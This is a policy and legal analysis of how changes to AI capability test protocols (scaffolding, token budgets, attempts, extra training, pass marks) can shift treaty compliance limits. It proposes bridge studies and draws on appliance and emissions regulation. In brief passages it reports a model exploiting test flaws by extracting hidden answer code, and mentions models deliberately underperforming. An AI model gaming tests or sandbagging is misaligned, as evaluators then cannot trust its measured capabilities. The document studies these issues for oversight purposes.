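Better agent software, or scaffolding, has produced some of the largest recorded jumps in test scores. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of software flaws of a common type. When another team built new software around the same model, the model exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts.

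That was two years ago, and recent results are more mixed. In February, METR (2026) tested whether specialised coding products would beat the general-purpose software it normally uses. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Anthropic's Claude Code and GPT-5 in OpenAI's Codex, and compared the results with those from its own software. Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of random resamples of the data, and Codex in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's computing budget barely changed its result.

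This may be partly because companies design these products for a user who checks in on the work, whereas the test gives the model nobody to consult. GPT-5 sometimes ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present. In an earlier comparison, which METR could not run on exactly the same tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of less than an hour in Codex, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's own software.

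Gundlach, Brown and colleagues argue instead, based on a public leaderboard of AI agents, that the software sometimes matters nearly as much as the choice of model. The findings are compatible if new software helps a lot when the old software was poor and only a little when it was already decent. A committee that claims a large gain from new software should therefore expect questions about how good its previous software was.

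The best program also varies by model. METR's preliminary results suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in a simple program that takes one action at a time, while GPT-5 does better in one that generates several possible actions and picks the best. If an annex prescribes a single program, replacing it could hurt one company and help its competitor. Testers can avoid this by running both programs and keeping the better result, but that increases the effort further.

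Even a change that isn't intended as elicitation can affect scores. When METR moved its tests to a different software platform, it compared five models on the old tasks, and two of them, GPT-4o and o3, did significantly worse on the new platform. The effect was small compared with that of the new tasks. But a committee would probably list such a move as routine maintenance, so a legal adviser should ask for a comparison of scores on the two platforms before accepting that label.

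Some software changes, though, only correct mistakes. While testing the coding products, METR found that its scoring program was rejecting some correct answers because they contained extra spaces or line breaks. It rescored those runs, and no developer could reasonably have objected.

### Computing budget per attempt

Testers usually cap how much work a model may do on one attempt, often in tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. In March 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular raised these caps well above the usual levels. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the cap rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate rose by roughly the same amount each time the cap doubled.

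This pattern gives a committee no natural place to stop. If *B* is the budget in tokens, the score behaves roughly like

*S*(*B*) = *a* + *b* log₂ *B*,

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.3 doublings. If each one added four points, a model at 48% would rise to about 65%, so a larger budget alone could produce a jump like the one in the opening case.

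AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that this step from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raises the leading models' time horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. The time horizon here is the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time. One of AISI's exercises simulates an attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

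Larger budgets help much less on some other tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, using simple methods and five runs per task. Raising the budget from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added 11.7 percentage points on average on a set of advanced mathematics problems, though the gain varied widely between models. Nearly doubling an already large budget added 0.3 points on a software engineering benchmark, and a far bigger increase added about as little on a medical benchmark. But on AISI's short hacking tasks, all ten models were still improving at the cap of 50 million tokens.

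Larger token budgets don't always raise scores on hacking tests either. *Cybench* is a widely used set of 40 challenges from hacking competitions. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports that one model ran out of tokens on about 81% of the *Cybench* tasks it failed, yet a substantially larger budget barely improved its results. A model that runs out of tokens may be stuck. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found that larger budgets did raise success on *Cybench*, though far from uniformly, and brought no meaningful gain on a test of defensive investigation. A committee can't assume that a gain from a larger budget on attack tasks will carry over to other red lines, or even to every model on the same tasks.

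Switching from a token cap to a dollar cap could also change which models pass, even if the committee described the two as equivalent. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) capped the cost of each task in dollars. Claude Opus 4.5 did poorly at low budgets because its tokens were expensive, but it could achieve the best results with a large enough budget. A dollar cap would allow more effort whenever prices fell, even without a revision to the protocol.

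Raising the token budget adds effort, but it can bring the test closer to what the reference actor could do. AISI paid about $10 on average for a run with the 50-million-token cap. At that price, the two graduates with $100,000 in the hypothetical Annex A could make ten such attempts at each of 100 tasks for about $10,000. If the old test had stopped the model at 2.5 million tokens, it would have understated what they could do.

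### Number of attempts

For a task with a 5% chance of success per try, the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, gives a chance of at least one success that grows quickly:

- 1 attempt: 5%
- 10 attempts: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%
- 50 attempts: 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%

Published tests have varied widely in how many attempts they allow. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) lists 10 for the joint test of OpenAI's o1 by the British and American government institutes, 12 for OpenAI's own test of o3 and o4-mini, and 30 for Anthropic's test of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A model with a 5% chance of solving a task on each attempt would solve it at least once 40%, 46% or 79% of the time under these limits.

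The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. Tasks differ, so it fails badly when applied to a model's average score. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed group half the time, its average would be 50%, and the formula would predict 99.9% after ten attempts. Its actual success rate would level off at about 67%, much as the model in the opening case levelled off at 64%.

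A committee can raise a score in this way without asking testers to run anything new. Suppose testers make *n* attempts at a task and *c* of them succeed. Researchers usually estimate the chance that *k* attempts would include at least one success as

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n*. With three successes in 12 attempts, the result is 25% for one attempt and 75% for four. The protocol therefore has to state both how many attempts the testers make and how many the score allows. A revision that changes only the second number may look like a change in how testers report their results, but it can triple the score.

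Another setting is the feedback a model gets between attempts. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many subjects. Resubmitting raised scores by 25.2 points over the first answer when models were told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when they were not. This feedback is realistic for hacking, but less so for open-ended scientific advice.

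Real attackers may also be unable to retry. Wei and colleagues contrast a file that attackers can copy and study on their own machines with a login page that locks the account after several failures. Allowing the model ten attempts would be fair for the file, but on the login page it would give the model chances that no attacker has. If Annex A describes an attacker who gets one try, a revision that allows ten moves the limit rather than just adding effort, because it tests for a different and lesser danger.

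### Extra training of the model

Extra training can be cheap. Wei and colleagues assumed an attacker with eight hours on one high-end chip and no outside help. They gave this attacker five ways to improve a hacking agent built on an open model:

- try each task repeatedly;
- let each run go on for longer;
- have the model rewrite its own instructions after a failure;
- train the model on its own successful solutions; and
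- have the model redesign the agent's workflow.

Within that budget, success on challenges from a competition for high school students could rise by more than 40% relative to the starting level. A 40% relative increase would take a model from 48% to 67%. Only one of the five methods trains the model, so the result is evidence about low-budget effort in general.

*Cyber-Zero* (2025) reports the effect of training alone. A fairly small open model's first-attempt success rate on a university's hacking challenges rose from 2.0% to 7.7% after extra training on such tasks. Whether a gain like this changes a compliance finding depends on how close the model was to the pass mark beforehand.

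OpenAI ran a more demanding exercise before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could. They trained one version on tasks related to creating biological threats, with web browser access, and another on hacking challenges. Both still performed worse than OpenAI's o3, which was below the "High" level in the company's safety policy. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's internal safety advisory group reviewed the work and agreed that the larger model had not reached that level.

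So even heavy training doesn't always change a model's status. But the company was testing its own product, and the conclusion holds only for mid-2025 training methods. A committee that repeated the exercise with newer methods might get a different answer for the same weights.

Extra training is easiest to defend when the reference actor could do it too, as many people could with an open model. It is harder to defend when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and doesn't let customers train it. The committee could still argue that someone might steal the weights, but then it would be assuming a different actor from the ordinary user. Since training can teach a skill as well as reveal one, the protocol should limit both the computing time and the training material that testers may use. Otherwise, a revision that changed only the material could make the model more capable without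 appearing to change the level of effort.

### The pass mark and the confidence required

Lowering the pass mark from 50% to 40% doesn't change any model's score, but it openly moves the limit, and states would easily recognise that. Changing the rules for turning test runs into a finding can also move the limit, while appearing to be only a statistical adjustment.

One such rule sets how reliably a model has to succeed. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes when METR required it to succeed 50% of the time, but only about 30 minutes when METR required 80%. A treaty that banned horizons above one hour would therefore prohibit the model if it used the 50% requirement but allow it at 80%.

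A revision that shifts the burden of proof also moves the limit for every model near it. The 95% confidence interval for the longer horizon ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If the treaty's limit is two hours, the best estimate is above it, but an accuser who had to show that the whole interval was above the limit would fail, and so would a developer who had to show that it was all below. The treaty therefore has to specify who bears the burden of proof, as the American seismic panel did when it chose to risk false accusations.

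Statistical revisions can also correct errors. In March, METR fixed a mistake in the formula it uses to calculate horizons, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. It also tried other reasonable ways of fitting a curve to the same results, which lowered recent models' horizons by as much as 35% but did not show that the existing method was wrong. A committee that replaced one defensible formula with another would be making a choice, and could do so knowing which models would benefit.

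The rule for scoring cheating had an even larger effect in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model often exploited flaws in the test, for example by extracting hidden code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon was about 11.3 hours when METR counted these runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. It usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense for a test of software engineering. For a red line on hacking, a committee might argue that breaking into the test is itself evidence of the forbidden ability. Changing the rule for that reason would change which ability the test measures.

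### The assumed reference actor

Companies already describe reference actors in their safety policies, though loosely. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a threshold for models that significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" to create and use weapons of mass destruction. Changing that description alters how many attempts, how much computing and how much training the testers should allow, but it doesn't directly alter any score.

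At AISI's average cost of $10 a run, an attacker with $50 could make five attempts on a target, and one with $500 could make 50. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success, the first attacker would succeed 23% of the time and the second 92%. Raising the attacker's budget in Annex A from $50 to $500 could therefore put a model in breach, even if the committee didn't change the tasks or the pass mark.

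A more powerful actor is also harder for testers to imitate. Barnett and Thiergart think testers can probably outdo amateurs but might not match a government's specialists, whose abilities are secret. If a revision changed the actor from a lone criminal to a foreign intelligence service, the written limit would become stricter, but the test would be less able to show that a model complied with it.

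Choosing a new actor moves the limit, because states agreed to prevent what the old one could do. But if the treaty describes the actor in general terms, such as "a typical criminal group", and the annex only estimates that group's resources, correcting the estimate does not move the limit. This would apply if new police evidence showed that such groups have ten times as much money as the annex assumed.

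### Gains differ between models

Each of these changes raises some models' scores more than others. AISI found that newer models generally gain more from a larger computing budget, although they did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks. The leading models of late 2026 are newer than any in these studies, so the older figures may understate how much a larger budget would help them.

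Separate attempts show the opposite pattern. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that shared the same total budget. With ten attempts, the average score on Humanity's Last Exam rose from 42% to 61%, but newer models tended to gain less than older ones on all five benchmarks in the comparison. On the mathematics problems, three of the newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. More attempts can therefore lower a score if the committee shortens each one to keep the total budget the same.

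The effect of one change can also depend on another. In the same study, ten attempts began to outperform a single attempt at a total of about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam, but only at 9 to 10 million on the mathematics problems. If a committee raises both the budget and the number of attempts, it can't find their combined effect by measuring each separately and adding the results. A model that deliberately underperforms can make any of these gains look smaller than they are.

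Raising the limit to offset the average increase in scores can therefore still change which models comply. Suppose a revision raises scores by 12 points on average, and the committee raises the limit from 50% to 62%. The average model is no closer to the limit than before. But a newer model that gains 20 points goes from 48% to 68% and is now in breach, while an older model that gains only three goes from 52% to 55% and is now compliant.

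## Measure how many models change status

Gains differ so much between models that nobody can tell from the wording of a revision which models it will put in breach. Testers can find out with a bridge study, in which they run the old and new protocols on the same models and count the status changes, meaning the models that move between compliant and in breach only because the protocol changed.

### Running both protocols on the same models

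The committee should first choose its reference models, before anyone has seen a score under the new protocol. Most should have old scores near the pass mark, because a revision is most likely to change their status. A few should score well above or below it, to show whether stronger models gain more.

Testers then run both protocols on the same version of each model. They should rerun the old protocol even if they already have scores from it, because the developer may have updated the model since. At AISI's average of $10 a run, testing ten models with ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $100,000, which is modest for a treaty body.

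Suppose the committee picks ten models, including the one from the opening case whose score rose from 48% to 64%, and keeps the pass mark at 50%.

| Old score | New score | Gain | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 30 | 8 | Compliant under both |
| 28 | 37 | 9 | Compliant under both |
| 31 | 42 | 11 | Compliant under both |
| 36 | 49 | 13 | Compliant under both |
| 41 | 55 | 14 | Changes to in breach |
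| 44 | 58 | 14 | Changes to in breach |
| 46 | 63 | 17 | Changes to in breach |
| 48 | 64 | 16 | Changes to in breach |
| 53 | 70 | 17 | In breach under both |
| 60 | 76 | 16 | In breach under both |

Four models move into breach and none move out, so the number in breach rises from two to six. The committee should report the two directions separately, because a revision that put three models in breach and cleared three others would leave the total the same while affecting six developers.

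If a revision also replaces tasks, testers need extra runs to separate the effects. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the January update that changed both the tasks and the software platform, is close to a bridge study. METR compared the two platforms on the old tasks and, for three models, on the new tasks. On the old tasks, o3's time horizon was 94 minutes with the old platform and 78 with the new one. On the new tasks, it was 116 and 119 minutes respectively, so the rise in o3's published figure came from the tasks.

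The same results show how much the count depends on where the limit is. METR's comparison gives old and new horizons for seven models. With a limit of two hours, only o3 would have changed status, because its horizon rose from 94 minutes to 121. With a limit of three hours, only GPT-5 would have, and with a limit of four hours, no model would have. With a limit of five minutes, the revision would have cleared two early versions of GPT-4, whose horizons fell from 8.5 and 5.4 minutes to about 3.5. So a committee can't assume from a bridge study done for one red line that the same revision would be harmless at another.

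### How far to trust the count

o3 would have been over the two-hour limit by one minute, with a 95% confidence interval from 74 minutes to 201. Findings this close to the line are partly luck. For a test of *n* tasks and a score of *p*, the standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

With 100 tasks and a score near 50%, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 2,400 tasks.

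*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates two sources of this error. First, a model can answer the same question differently each time. Second, the test contains only some of the questions that testers could have asked, and another set might have been easier. If a treaty's score clause names these exact 100 tasks, only the first source matters, because no other tasks are relevant. Under an ability clause or a reference-actor clause, the tasks represent cyberattacks in general, so both sources matter.

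The first source alone can change a model's status. The model in the opening case solves each of 32 tasks only half the time, so its score varies by about 3 points from run to run around the expected 48. If testers repeated the old protocol on the same tasks, the model would have about a 30% chance of reaching the 50% pass mark.

The committee should therefore run the old protocol twice and count the status changes between the two runs. If one of the ten models changes status, the revision may not have caused all four changes in the table. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a "null test" of this kind, which compares a model with itself. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for comparing test results, warns that two tests of the same model can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models.

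Testers can reduce this noise by repeating the old protocol and averaging the scores. Averaging ten runs cuts the opening model's chance of reaching 50% by luck from 30% to less than 2%. Counting a task as solved if any of ten attempts succeeds is different from averaging, because it raises the expected score from 48 to 64. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against reducing noise by lowering a model's "temperature", the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this changes how the model behaves. In one of Miller's examples, it raises the expected score on a true-or-false test from 67% to 75%. A committee that lowered the temperature to reduce noise would therefore be revising the protocol again.

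Paired comparison reduces the second source of error because both protocols use the same tasks, and a task that is very hard under one is usually hard under the other. If the test happens to contain too many easy tasks, both scores rise, and most of that effect cancels out of the difference between them. If testers instead treated the two total scores, 48 and 64, as results from unrelated tests, each score's error of about 5 points would give the 16-point gain a standard error of about 6.9 points.

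A paired comparison uses this by looking at each task separately. If the model solves *b* tasks only under the new protocol and *c* tasks only under the old one, the gain is (*b* − *c*)/*n* and its standard error is

√(*b* + *c* − (*b* − *c*)²/*n*) / *n*.

For the opening model, *b* is 16 and *c* is 0, which gives a standard error of about 3.7 points. An unpaired comparison would need about three and a half times as many tasks to be as precise. Combining pairing with averaging can increase precision further. In Wang's example of a programming test with 164 questions, the smallest difference between two models that an unpaired comparison can reliably detect is 11 points. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with averaging reduces it to between 2 and 4.

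Pairing makes the estimate of the gain more precise, but it does much less to pin down a model's position relative to the pass mark. In the ten-model example, none of the four models that changed status was clearly compliant before the revision. If the tasks are a sample of a wider range of attacks, even the model that scored 41 has a 95% interval that just reaches 50. The committee could be almost certain that the revision raises scores and still be unsure which models it moves over the line. A report that lists four changes of status should therefore also give, for each model, the likelihood of getting the same finding if the test were repeated.

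These calculations also assume that the tasks are independent. If the 100 tasks came from 20 simulated company networks, with five tasks on each, a model that couldn't get into a network might fail all five. In the worst case, the test would have only 20 independent results, and the standard error would be 11 points instead of 5. On one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this dependence made the standard error three times as large. Underestimates like this seem to be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 finding that standard errors in typical evaluations of language models are 40 to 60% too small.

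### The American rule for appliances

Once the committee knows how much a revision raises scores, it can move the pass mark to compensate. US law already has a procedure for this in the field of household appliances. The Department of Energy sets both the efficiency standards that products such as refrigerators must meet and the tests that measure them, so a new test could tighten or loosen a standard without anyone having decided to do so. Section 6293(e) of title 42 of the U.S. Code (2010) deals with this in four steps:

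1. The department works out how far the new test would alter the measured efficiency of any product.
2. If it would, the department must amend the standard at the same time. It runs the new test on a representative sample of products that barely meet the old standard, and their average result becomes the new standard.
3. Models already in use that met the old standard count as meeting the new one. So do later versions with the same energy characteristics.
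4. The department's separate duty to review how strict the standards should be stays as it was.

In the ten-model example, the models that barely complied scored 46 and 48. Under the new protocol they score 63 and 64, so the new pass mark is their average, 63.5. Three models are now in breach instead of six, and only the opening model, which now scores 64, has changed status.

One of the two reference models is over the limit because when a pass mark is the average of several models' scores, some of those models will be above it unless they all score the same. The third step deals with this by protecting models already in use. The opening model would stay lawful, but a new model that also scored 64 would be in breach, even if it too would have scored 48 under the old protocol.

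The rule works best when a new test moves every product by the same amount. The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2021), a regulation on testing refrigerators, gives an example. The test adds a fixed 84 kilowatt-hours a year for an automatic icemaker instead of measuring the electricity it uses, assuming that a household uses 1.8 pounds of ice a day. Later surveys found that typical use was 0.59 pounds, which reduces the addition to 28 kilowatt-hours. The change would cut the measured energy use of every model with an icemaker by 56 kilowatt-hours, so the department proposed to lower the legal maximum by the same amount, which would have kept every refrigerator's status the same.

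Manufacturers objected anyway, because they would have had to recertify and relabel their products for no practical benefit. The department agreed to keep using the old figure until it next amended the standards. Even a neutral revision can create work for the people who have to comply with it, and sometimes the easiest solution is to introduce it with the next real change in the limit.

### Score equating in schools

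School examiners have a similar problem when they change an exam and want to compare its results with earlier years. They solve it by equating, or linking, the two exams, which means working out which score on the new one corresponds to a given score on the old one. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks how well American pupils are doing, has two main ways to do this. One uses the questions that an exam shares with the previous one, normally 70 to 80% of them. The other gives the two versions to randomly chosen groups of pupils, so that any difference between their results comes from the exam or from chance.

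Donoghue and Xu's *2024 NAEP Digital Device Bridge Study for Mathematics and Reading* describes how officials tested a switch from one type of computer to another. They randomly assigned final-year pupils to the old or new device and gave both groups the same questions. The average score per question in mathematics was 37.8% on the old device and 37.7% on the new one. Officials assigned slightly more than half of the pupils to the old device so that they could still report a trend if the results didn't match. An AI committee could take the same precaution by keeping the old protocol in force until its bridge study is finished.

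AI testers can start a model afresh each time, so the same model can take both versions of a test without remembering the first, as a pupil would. But they have far fewer test-takers than school examiners do. NAEP had this problem with its smaller groups. American Indian and Alaska Native pupils scored 5.6 points higher in mathematics on the old device, with a standard error of 5.8. Donoghue and Xu correctly report that this is not statistically significant, but a real difference of ten points could easily have gone undetected. A committee with two or three models near the line would be in a similar position, so it shouldn't treat "no significant effect" as proof that a revision is neutral.

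Equating also offers other ways to calculate a new pass mark. The simplest is to add the average gain of all ten models, 13.5 points, to the old mark. This happens to give 63.5 again. But the new protocol also spreads the models further apart, since the weaker ones gain less. Linear equating allows for this by matching both the average and the spread of the scores. The average rises from 40.9 to 54.4, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is 1.26 times as large. The old pass mark was 9.1 points above the old average, so the new one is

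54.4 + 1.26 × 9.1 = 65.9.

A third method uses only the two models on either side of the line. Their scores rose from 48 to 64 and from 53 to 70. An old score of 50 is two-fifths of the way from 48 to 53, so it corresponds to a new score of 66.4.

| Method | New pass mark | Models in breach | Status changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the mark alone | 50 | 6 | 4 |
| Average of the models that barely complied | 63.5 | 3 | 1 |
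| Add the average gain | 63.5 | 3 | 1 |
| Match the average and the spread | 65.9 | 2 | 0 |
| Interpolate between the nearest models | 66.4 | 2 | 0 |

All the methods except the first are reasonable attempts to keep the limit as strict as it was, but they give different results for the opening model. The gap between 63.5 and 65.9 is smaller than the standard error of a single score. A committee that chose its method after seeing the results would in effect be deciding whether to ban that model.

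### If the old test missed the danger

The main objection to all of these adjustments is that they still allow dangers the old test missed. Suppose the states chose 50% because they thought a criminal using a model at that level could carry out about half of the attacks in the test. The new protocol then shows that criminals who can retry do much better than the old scores suggested. With the model that went from 46 to 63, they could carry out 63 of the 100 attacks. If the committee raises the pass mark to 63.5, this model stays lawful even though the committee now knows that the danger is greater than the states thought when they chose the limit.

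By contrast, when anti-doping authorities retested stored samples from London 2012, they treated the new positives as violations that the old test had missed. They did not adjust the rules to keep the number of positive results constant.

AIR's *NAEP Framework and Trend Considerations* (2022) discusses a version of this problem in the school exam. If officials keep an old definition of a subject to compare results over time, but the subject has changed, the exam can miss real progress. An AI test that stays comparable with its first version could likewise miss new ways of using a model. A bridge study wouldn't reveal this, because it only compares the two protocols with each other.

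The fourth step of the appliance rule is a partial answer. The department first makes the new test neutral and can then argue openly for a stricter standard. An AI committee could likewise move the pass mark to 63.5 while proposing that the states lower it to 50. The states would then see that they were being asked to ban three more models that had been lawful under the old test, plus the opening model if it had no protection.

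The drawback is that a model that can break into banks could do a great deal of damage while governments negotiate. Waiting does little harm with refrigerators, since the manufacturers' association estimated that an icemaker costs about $3 a year to run. Protecting existing models is also harder to defend for AI, because it would let one developer keep selling a model that scores 64 while banning a competitor's equally capable one. The protected model could also become more dangerous as criminals get better tools.

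Whether the objection succeeds depends largely on how the states chose 50%. Adjusting the pass mark preserves their bargain if they looked at existing models' scores and drew the line above the models they were willing to allow. But if they based the line on what an attacker could do, the adjustment would keep a mistake in place.

In the second case, the committee can look for evidence outside both protocols. It could hire people who match the reference actor, give them the opening model and the stated budget, and count how many of the 100 tasks they complete. If they complete about 62, the old score of 48 was too low and the committee has little reason to raise the pass mark. If they complete about 50, most of the 16-point gain comes from effort that the reference actor couldn't make, and leaving the pass mark at 50% would ban models for the wrong reason.

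### Choosing the models that set the pass mark

The ten-model example is probably simpler than real data would be, because the new protocol leaves the models in the same order. When the order stays the same, some pass mark will leave every finding unchanged. In this example, any mark above 64% and no higher than 70% would do. But if one model goes from 48% to 68% and another from 52% to 55%, no pass mark can keep the first compliant and the second in breach, so the committee has to accept at least one status change.

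There may also be very few models near the line, and two are a weak basis for a pass mark that applies to everyone. If the tasks are a sample, the average of 63.5 has a margin of error of about 7 points either way, even if the errors in the two scores are independent. Adding more models means including some further from the line, which changes the pass mark. If the committee counts every score from 41 to 48 as "barely complied", it has four models, which average 60 under the new protocol. With the pass mark at 60, the model that went from 46 to 63 is also in breach.

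New data can also change the result. The Department of Energy (2016) had to revise its proposed formula for converting water heater ratings from an old test to a new one after it received more test results.

This gives everyone involved a reason to argue for models that suit them. In the refrigerator case, the manufacturers' association also wanted a new formula for the energy used in defrosting. By its own figures, the formula would change the measured energy use of one common type of refrigerator by between −1.4% and +5.4%, with an average of 0.8%. It suggested raising the legal maximum for that type by 2.5%, which would have given the average refrigerator more room under the limit than before. The department did not adopt the formula, mainly because Samsung had questioned its accuracy.

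European carmakers went further while the EU was replacing its laboratory test for carbon dioxide emissions. The EU planned to set its 2025 and 2030 targets as percentage cuts from a single 2021 value for the whole EU fleet, based on results from the new test, so high results would make the later targets easier to meet. De Carbonnel's *EU warns carmakers manipulating new emissions tests* reports that in July 2018 the EU's research centre found carmakers were declaring emissions 4.5% higher on average than the ones they measured. Data on two cars showed that testers had started with a depleted battery, which made the engine burn more fuel. *Documents reveal*, an account of the same findings by the campaign group Transport & Environment, points out that high results carried no penalty at the time because the limits in force still used the old test.

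An AI developer could do something similar if a treaty protected existing models. Its model that went from 46 to 63 would be exempt whatever it scored, so the developer could help the testers get the highest possible score from it. If they reached 69, the new limit would be 66.5 instead of 63.5, and the developer's next model could score 66 and still comply. A government that wanted a stricter limit might instead favour reference models that gain very little from the new methods.

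EU officials proposed using measured emissions instead of the figures carmakers declared. The AI equivalent would be for the committee's own testers to run both protocols, with the same effort on every model. The committee could also replace its choice of models with a rule, such as testing every model that scored between 40% and 49% in the past two years. That works only if the models are still available. METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because developers had withdrawn some of them. It had run two others on the new tasks, using the old platform, before they became unavailable.

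## Decide whether the change is procedural or substantive

A bridge study tells a committee how many models its revision would put in breach, but not whether the committee was entitled to put them there. That depends on whether the revision is procedural or substantive. A procedural change alters how the parties find out whether someone is complying, and a substantive change alters what they have to comply with. There are at least five tests for telling them apart, and each counts a revision as substantive for a different reason:

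- it changes the text of the treaty;
- it changes the status of a model;
- it alters an essential element of what the states agreed;
- the states could not have foreseen it when they joined; or
- it goes beyond the power that the states delegated to the committee.

### A change in the treaty text

The simplest test is to compare the treaty's text before and after the revision. Parliaments ratify that text, so if it hasn't changed, each state still has exactly the obligation its parliament approved. A lawyer can apply this test in an afternoon without running any models. It also stops a committee from rewriting the treaty and calling the result a technical update.

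The trouble is that the answer depends on where the drafters put the testing protocol. If it is in an annex, which is legally part of the treaty, fixing a misspelt file name in one of the tasks is a substantive change. If it is in a separate document, the committee could raise the number of attempts per task from one to a thousand and the change would still be procedural. In the opening case, neither the main article nor the 50% pass mark changed, but the model still went from lawful to banned. A change to the wording of the limit is good evidence that a revision is substantive, but unchanged wording is very weak evidence that it is procedural.

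### A change in a model's status

A government with an AI company in its country mostly wants to know whether the company can still release its model. Under the status test, a revision is substantive if it changes whether any model complies. The test is based on the effect on those who have to obey, so a committee can't get around it by moving text from one document to another.

American judges have long accepted that a new test can make an old limit stricter. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), cement makers challenged a limit of 0.30 pounds of dust per ton of material fed into a new kiln. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had cited its own measurements at two plants to support it. At one plant, no sample took longer than 30 minutes, and a note suggested that the plant was holding back production. But companies would have to prove compliance over periods of up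 to two hours with the kiln at or above its maximum rate. The federal appeals court in Washington said that a significant difference between the two methods "raises serious questions about the validity of the standard" and told EPA to explain itself. States that chose 50% after seeing scores from one attempt per task could make the same complaint about a committee that checks compliance with ten attempts per task.

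In the cement case, the court also drew a distinction similar to the one between evidential and defining protocols. EPA had set a second limit, on how much light the smoke could block, which trained inspectors would judge by eye. The court did not object to inspectors using this method to spot possible violations, but it said that making the method itself the standard was a different issue. In one test, six inspectors looked at a plume known to block no light. All six said it blocked some, and three put the figure above 20%, although the legal limit was 10%.

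The same court went further in *Appalachian Power v. EPA*. A 1992 rule had required regular monitoring in a factory's permit if the underlying limit did not already provide for any. In 1998, EPA officials issued guidance telling state authorities to review existing monitoring too, and to add more wherever it seemed inadequate. The D.C. Circuit (2000) set the guidance aside. It held that test methods and the frequency of testing are "surely 'substantive' requirements" because they impose duties, and repeated that a new way of measuring can make a limit stricter. It also considered the cost to a company that has to test its chimney every month instead of once a year, at tens of thousands of dollars a time, which is a new burden even if the company passes every test.

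However, the "substantive" label had a fairly modest effect in that case. EPA had to use its ordinary rule-making procedure, with public notice and comment, but it didn't need a vote in Congress. A government challenging an AI committee can cite the case to argue that a new test deserves a proper procedure, but it would need another argument to show that the test requires ratification.

### The dispute over credible evidence

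In 1984 a federal court dismissed an EPA case against a steel mill because the agency had not proved the violation with its official test. Congress changed the law in 1990, and in 1997 the agency issued a rule allowing any credible evidence, such as readings from a monitor that runs all year. EPA's *Credible Evidence Revisions* (1997) insists that the rule "merely addresses an evidentiary issue" and leaves every limit as strict as before. The official test remained the benchmark, because other evidence counted only if it helped show whether the plant would have passed that test at the time. Chemical Week reported that both the agency and environmental groups called the rule a "housekeeping" step.

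Companies objected that some limits had never required them to comply every hour of the year. Official tests typically took place once every five years, and companies usually scheduled and ran them, so they could tune their equipment beforehand. Suppose a plant exceeds its limit during 1% of its operating hours. A single one-hour test has a 1% chance of catching it, while a monitor that runs all year would record about 88 hours of violations. EPA answered that a limit applies continuously unless otherwise specified, so the monitor only reveals violations that were already happening.

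A status test can't settle this kind of dispute, because both sides could accept that more plants would be found in violation and still disagree about what the limit had meant. AI testers would have the same disagreement over counting any success in ten attempts. When industry groups challenged the rule, the D.C. Circuit declined in 1998 to decide whether it made limits stricter, because the judges could not tell without a particular limit and evidence to consider.

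The status test also gives odd results. If testers fix a scoring program that rejects right answers over a stray line break, and a model goes from 49% to 51%, the repair counts as substantive, though few people would want parliaments to vote on it. Conversely, a much harsher test would count as procedural if no existing model scored near the pass mark when it was adopted, even if it banned every model released the following year. A status change is a good reason for states to look closely at a revision, but it doesn't show whether the committee was right.

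### Essential elements and the Euro 6 limit

The third test separates a treaty's essential elements from the details of carrying them out. States decide what to prohibit and let experts decide how to check compliance. Experts may correct errors and improve the checks, even if some lawful models become unlawful as a result, but they can't change the prohibition. EU law applies a similar test to powers that legislators delegate to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and a dispute over diesel cars shows how it works.

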